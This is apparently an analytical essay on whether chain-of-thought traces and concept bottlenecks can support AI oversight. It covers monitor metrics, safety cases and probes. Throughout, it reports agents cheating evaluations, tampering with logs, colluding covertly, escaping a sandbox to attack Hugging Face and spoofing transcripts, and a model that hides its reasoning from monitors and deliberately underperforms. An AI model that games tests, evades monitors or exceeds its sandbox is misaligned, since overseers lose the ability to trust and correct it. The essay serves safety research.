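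Greenblatt (2026) summarizes how agents developed a universal cheat for the evaluation within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unsanctioned message board.

Some of the reasoning was plain enough to alert any reader. A forum thread about *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes an agent that suspected another agent of uploading malicious datasets through a Hugging Face account. The first agent called this malicious and took no part. A monitor could therefore have learned about the attack from that agent's trace, even though the agent wasn't involved.

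According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an account on an Italian technology site, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Every monitorability score depends on the monitor reading what the model actually wrote. If agents can fake or alter transcripts, developers also have to protect the transcripts from them.

A readable trace helps only if someone reads it in time. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) places the activity leading up to the breach in May and the main attack between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI says it has since greatly increased its scrutiny of agents' chains of thought, which suggests that it wasn't reading them closely enough before.

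### The measures side by side

One measure CBM researchers use, the gain from intervention, has two versions. Skirzyński and colleagues define one as the model's accuracy after people correct some concepts minus its accuracy before. The other subtracts the accuracy of an ordinary network instead. If corrections raise a CBM's accuracy from 75% to 85% and an ordinary network scores 88%, the first gain is 10 points and the second is −3 points. The second is more relevant to a user who could have used the ordinary network.

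They also measure how much work a model saves when it passes uncertain cases to a person. If the model handles 40% of cases after someone has checked an average of 5% of the concepts per case, the saving is 35%. Unlike monitorability scores, this measure accounts for the person's attention.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | Concept values that disagree with their labels | Leakage, a bypass, or a correct value inferred from the wrong part of the picture |
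| Leakage scores | Extra information in single concept values or pairs of them | A bypass, a wrong name, or information spread over a combination of values |
| Gain from intervention | A label predictor that doesn't respond usefully to true concepts | A side channel that dominates ordinary predictions, or harm from correcting only some concepts |
| Legibility | Gibberish, private codes that look odd, and unexpected languages | Readable text that had no effect on the answer |
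| Coverage | Missing steps in the solution | A derivation written after the fact, or a motive that the solution didn't require |
| g-mean² | Tested behaviour that the trace doesn't reveal, and false alarms | Behaviour that the test didn't include |
| Detection rate when the model tries to evade | Concealment that a model can manage on request | Methods it didn't try, and how often it would conceal anything unprompted |

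Concept accuracy is only as reliable as the labels, although it looks like the most reliable of these measures. The noisy bird annotations affect much of the field, since 72 of the 123 CBM papers that Skirzyński and colleagues examined used the bird photographs.

### Why a high average isn't enough

An average can hide failures even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. In a benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues, a CBM checks whether a completed Sudoku is valid by predicting whether each of 27 rows, columns and blocks is correct. If it gets each of these right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it will still reject

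1 − 0.99²⁷ ≈ 24%

of valid boards, because a single error is enough.

A monitor can have a high g-mean² and still raise mostly false alarms if the behaviour it is meant to detect is extremely rare. Suppose an agent commits sabotage in 100 of a million runs, and a monitor has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. Its g-mean² is 0.89. It catches 90 of the 100 cases but also flags about 10,000 runs without sabotage, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Someone has to investigate every flag or decide which to ignore.

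Testing for rare misses takes many examples. A monitor that misses 1% of cases still has about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row. Even a perfect record would be evidence only about how well the monitor catches sabotage like that in the test.

The average is even more misleading when a model deliberately conceals some of its misbehaviour, because the hidden cases differ systematically from the ones that produced the score. If 98% of a model's misbehaviour is careless and openly described, a monitor can catch 98% overall and still miss every case the model tried to hide, and those may well be the most harmful.

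In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only the traces detected every successful attack. The detection rate fell substantially when OpenAI added a message saying that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to evade it. Astra wrote much shorter traces, and none at all in some successful attacks. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught every attack.

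A model that can recognise a test might also reveal more during it than it does elsewhere. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo says Astra's low rates of misbehaviour aren't substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra showed so much awareness of being evaluated and there was so little time for testing.

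To test whether a model could manipulate its monitorability score, OpenAI asked Astra to be either more or less monitorable on the impossible coding tasks. Astra could make its cheating harder to detect, but not easier. A model with this ability could score well in a test and reveal less afterwards if it could tell when it was being tested.

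## The case for relying on either for oversight

If a model reveals more in tests than in real use, even a high monitorability score offers little protection. Reading the intermediate step makes a system safer only if four premises hold:

1. Whatever matters about a decision passes through the intermediate step.
2. A monitor can understand what it reads there.
3. Further training and deployment don't change either of these.
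4. Someone can act on what the monitor finds.

Oversight needs all four. If a monitor correctly flags a plan for an attack that takes an afternoon, but nobody looks at the alert for a week, the attack will still succeed.

### What passes through the step

In a strict concept bottleneck model (CBM), every decision passes through the concept layer, and anyone can confirm this by checking what the label predictor receives. This guarantees that the decision depends only on the layer's scores, but not that the scores carry only the information their concept names describe. For example, scores that all mean "no" can still separate odd digits from even ones. A side channel that bypasses the layer removes the guarantee, as Zabounidis and colleagues' residual models showed.

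A language model can always bypass its trace by going back to the prompt, so the case for relying on traces depends on the need for serial computation. METR's experiments support this case, because models that had to work to use a clue almost always left evidence in the trace. In hint tests, models often don't mention hints that take no work to use. The trace should therefore show at least part of the planning for a long cyberattack, but there is much less reason to expect it to show a decision to leave one check out of a program.

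### What a monitor can understand

Anyone can compare the concept name "black wings" with the photograph, but the bird models' saliency maps suggest that understanding the name may not be enough to know what the network detected.

Traces are also mostly legible, despite exceptions such as DeepSeek-R1's nonsensical phrases, and they can include concepts that nobody specified in advance. Korbak and colleagues quote models that wrote "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. A concept layer can indicate sabotage only if its designer included sabotage as a concept and had examples to train on.

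### Whether it stays that way

A finished CBM doesn't change unless someone retrains it, although corrections may still fail on unfamiliar pictures.

This premise is the weakest of the four for traces. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well OpenAI's models reason without a trace and how well they can control the content of a trace. Models reasoned better without a trace when their base model had lower perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. Some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over the trace.

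The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale. The perplexity result is the most worrying, because pretraining aims to make models better at predicting text. The reinforcement learning result is less clear, because in the earlier study that The Decoder reported, training on checkable answers greatly reduced models' control over their traces. The effect probably depends on the details of the training.

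Developers may be able to train models to produce more monitorable traces. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a final training stage that rewards a trace for carrying information about the model's own output. The reward doesn't use a monitor, so the model can't earn it by fooling one. They tested this on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, including one trained to evade a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

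The method's obvious theoretical weakness is that a private code scores as highly on mutual information as plain English. Monitors did get better at predicting unsafe responses, so the models evidently weren't just inventing codes. But researchers had deliberately degraded the three models' monitorability, and recovering it there is probably easier than preserving it in a frontier model that gets better at working without a reasoning trace.

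### Whether anyone can act

A radiologist who disagrees with a concept value can correct it, and the knee model will use the corrected value in its grade. A chain-of-thought trace can't be repaired in a comparable way. If an agent writes that it will disable a security check, deleting the sentence doesn't remove whatever led it to write that. Overseers can instead block the action, have the model try again, pause the run or retrain the model.

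Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the developer can respond by sampling another action. Pausing a large training run is far more expensive, so a developer needs better evidence before doing it, or a rule set in advance for when to pause.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best available evidence on this premise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees' use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the stricter rule that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern.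 Responders should then pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm.

In September, an OpenAI agent in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that training resumed in October with internet access blocked. So at least one developer can act quickly on an alert and accept a costly delay. The incident is weaker evidence about subtle sabotage, because reaching the internet from a sealed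 environment is a clear violation.

### Is an incomplete trace good enough?

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, think traces offer a useful but fragile opportunity for oversight. They consider traces a valuable addition to other safeguards, but don't claim that a trace shows all of a model's reasoning. They want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train or release. If monitorability falls during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

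They also think a developer could reasonably supervise a model's reasoning if doing so greatly improved the model's behaviour and made it only slightly harder to monitor.

Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to make a model interpretable, including 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems. They argue, however, that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They count one as faithful only if its steps are sound, affect the answer and include all the relevant causes.

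In one of their examples, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. It writes that the third side is 16, but then adds 13 to the other two and gets the correct answer, 30. Following the written steps would give 33, so the model must have got the 13 from computation that the trace doesn't show. They also imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while its trace reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the trace would look for the fault in the wrong place.

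The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both. Barez and colleagues accept that traces are useful for communication, and say that a trace can omit some internal computation and still give enough insight for a particular task. They mainly demand that people verify a trace before relying on it as an explanation. Korbak and colleagues mostly want to use traces to catch misbehaviour, which doesn't require a full explanation.

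Incomplete traces are a bigger problem when a trace looks clean than when it looks incriminating. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs involve sabotage, and a monitor flags 80% of those runs and 0.1% of the others. A flag raises the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 89%, while a clean trace lowers it to 0.2%. Now suppose the agent hides its intentions well enough that the monitor flags only 11% of the sabotage. A flag still raises the probability to about 53%, but a clean trace lowers it only to 0.9%. An incriminating trace is therefore worth investigating even if traces are often incomplete. The objection of Barez and colleagues is strongest when someone relies on a clean trace, as a doctor does when accepting a model's diagnosis because its reasoning looks sound.

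Some researchers who study the internals of neural networks agree that reading traces is useful now, but expect that oversight will eventually have to inspect internal states directly. Every token in a trace comes from a large computation that the text doesn't record, so forcing a model to put all its thinking into words can't fully succeed. Models are bad at hiding their reasoning now, but these researchers think it is unwise to take comfort from that while expecting rapid progress at everything else.

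That criticism is stronger now, because Astra can control what its trace says far better than its predecessor could. The usual reply is that the alternative, studying models' internals, isn't ready. Korbak and colleagues say that turning this research into reliable tools for overseeing agents will take further breakthroughs, and the third position's own supporters doubt that today's methods are good enough. This is a good reason to keep using traces, but not a reason to expect them to remain sufficient.

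### Why designers keep the step, or give it up

A strict concept layer usually reduces accuracy when its list of concepts is incomplete, as it did with the 22 bird concepts, and completing the list is often impractical. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that generating concepts automatically works only when someone can describe them in words and a large pretrained model can recognise them, conditions that often aren't met in specialised fields. A designer who needs better accuracy is therefore tempted to add unnamed units or allow leakage, though some leakage may be benign.

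Unlike concept bottlenecks, chain-of-thought traces make models more capable, so developers would have models produce them even if nobody read them. Safety researchers have therefore gained a readable intermediate step without having to persuade developers to add one. But if an unreadable method of reasoning works better, the commercial pressure that led developers to adopt traces will favour replacing them.

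A loss of interpretability would also be harder to notice in a language model than in a CBM. If a designer adds a side channel to a CBM, an auditor can find it in the design and measure how much the model uses it. A language model's chain of thought could stay just as long and fluent while more of the important reasoning moved into the activations.

OpenAI has proposed a common limit that would partly change the incentive. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests perplexity as one of the shared measures. It cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, since a developer that waits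 alone may lose ground to its rivals. Perplexity makes some sense as a warning sign because it is linked to reasoning without a trace, but it doesn't measure whether a monitor can catch anything.

### Reasoning in continuous vectors

When a language model writes a token, it reduces a vector of internal numbers to one choice from its vocabulary. With 100,000 possible tokens, that choice carries at most about 17 bits. The next pass through the network uses the chosen token and stored activations from earlier positions. In continuous-vector reasoning, the model instead feeds the vector straight back in as its next input. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, although a network could use only part of that.

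The argument that long reasoning needs written tokens would fail for a model that could pass results from its late layers back to its early ones without turning them into text. Such a model could continue its chain of reasoning for as long as the developer allowed. Korbak and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues (2024) and Geiping and colleagues (2025) on models that do more of their serial reasoning internally in this way. They warn that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

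If Fortune's report that Astra uses a looped Transformer is right, a related idea had reached a leading product by late 2026. A looped Transformer repeats its layers, which gives it more serial steps before each token. But if the number of loops is fixed, a long enough calculation still has to go through the text. Astra still writes traces, and longer ones still help its monitors. The evidence therefore suggests a partial shift towards internal reasoning, but it doesn't show that a frontier developer has replaced the trace with continuous vectors.

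*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) mentions training a second model to translate the vectors into text as a possible way to keep future systems monitorable. Like the concept outputs of a multi-task bird model, the translation could be accurate on every example anyone checked and still have no effect on the answer, which would come from the vectors. Researchers would have to edit the vectors themselves to find out whether the translation had identified what mattered.

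### Could a language model have a concept layer?

The concept bottleneck design carries over easily to language models when the task is narrow. A model that sorts reviews into positive and negative could first score concepts such as "complains about the service" or "would buy again", and a small label predictor could then classify the review from those scores alone. Annotators can check the concepts by reading each review, just as they can check them for a bird by looking at its picture.

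Writing text is much harder. The model would have to choose every token from its concept scores, so the concepts would have to distinguish "nine" from "9", or one name for a variable in a program from another. No practical list of human-named concepts could do that, so the designer would have to add unnamed units, and the model might then rely on them for nearly everything. If the concept layer and the output layer were both simple matrices, Tapli and colleagues' algebra would also apply, and with enough concepts the names would hardly constrain the predictions.

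A Transformer also has a bypass that an image classifier doesn't. Suppose the concept layer sits at the top of the network, just before the output. Every token choice passes through it, but the layers below can also use activations they computed at earlier tokens. A plan could develop in those layers over hundreds of tokens without appearing as a concept. The concept layer would then describe each word choice but reveal little about the plan behind them. To close this route, a designer would have to force all information passed between positions through named concepts, which would probably make the model far less capable.

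Open-ended action also makes some concepts hard to label. The most useful concepts for a monitor would include "intends to evade oversight", but no dataset records a model's true intentions. Labels for actions are more realistic, because a developer who built the test environment knows whether a command deletes data, contacts an outside server or changes someone's permissions. Developers could require an agent to predict these properties before each action, and use a fixed rule to decide from the predictions whether the action goes ahead.

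That would be a real bottleneck for permission to act, and programs could check many of the predictions against what happened. But it would cover only listed harms. A sequence of individually permitted commands could still add up to an attack, just as many individually uninformative concepts together revealed whether a digit was even.

### What a safety case would have to show

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed extending them to training, because the Hugging Face attack came from models that hadn't been released. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power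 will be difficult.

The guidelines keep graders away from traces and call for monitoring with high recall, so that it misses few real cases. 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the accompanying procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

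Suppose part of such a case claims that a monitor reading traces will catch a model's attempts to sabotage its own safety tests. The developer would need to show:

- that the model can't carry out this sabotage without writing down something incriminating;
- that the monitor finds the evidence even when the model tries to hide it;
- that training hasn't taught the model to leave such evidence out;
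- that someone would stop the run, or discard the test results, before the sabotage did any harm.

Astra usually evaded both a trace monitor and OpenAI's production monitoring when it deliberately failed multiple-choice questions, which already contradicts the claim for that behavior. The evidence is better for long hidden calculations, which OpenAI's monitor caught every time. A developer who bases a safety case on traces therefore has to specify which harms it covers and redo it for each new model.

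A chain-of-thought trace could never be enough for oversight on its own, and OpenAI doesn't treat it as enough. OpenAI says it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as a model gets wider access. The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate argument for deployment.

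Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the full list a good goal but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because it relies on listing risks. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model strategically gave it up. That seems right for monitoring in particular, because an abandoned attempt may leave no sign in the model's actions, and the trace could be the only place to see it.

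### What probes can add

A probe of internal activations can respond to information that never appears in the text, such as the values DeepSeek V3 computed over rows of dots. Koh and colleagues used probes of this kind to look for bird attributes.

OpenAI already uses activations for monitoring. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's classifiers check them at every sampled token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The system adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is a useful test of speed, but OpenAI knew about that attack when it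 expanded the system, so the result doesn't show how well the monitoring would do against a new kind of attack.

The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan for when traces stop working and doesn't use other techniques that look inside the model. The second claim, taken literally, conflicts with OpenAI's use of activation classifiers. But those classifiers mainly select cases for closer review, and the later stages still rely on the trace where there is one. If a probe flags an empty trace, the investigator has little to examine except the model's actions.

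Probes also share several weaknesses with concept layers. A probe for deception needs labelled examples of deception, and it may learn whatever else those examples have in common. Its output has no effect on what the model does next, so high accuracy can't show that the model uses the information the probe has found. And if a developer rewards the model when a probe doesn't flag it, training could teach the model to evade the probe, much as Baker and colleagues' penalty taught models to leave their plans out of the trace.

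Even so, a second monitor that misses different attempts could help a great deal. If a trace monitor and a probe each miss 10% of sabotage attempts, both will miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attempts. A quick decision that leaves nothing in the trace might also produce only a brief signal in the activations, so a safety case would need to include a measurement of how often the two fail together.
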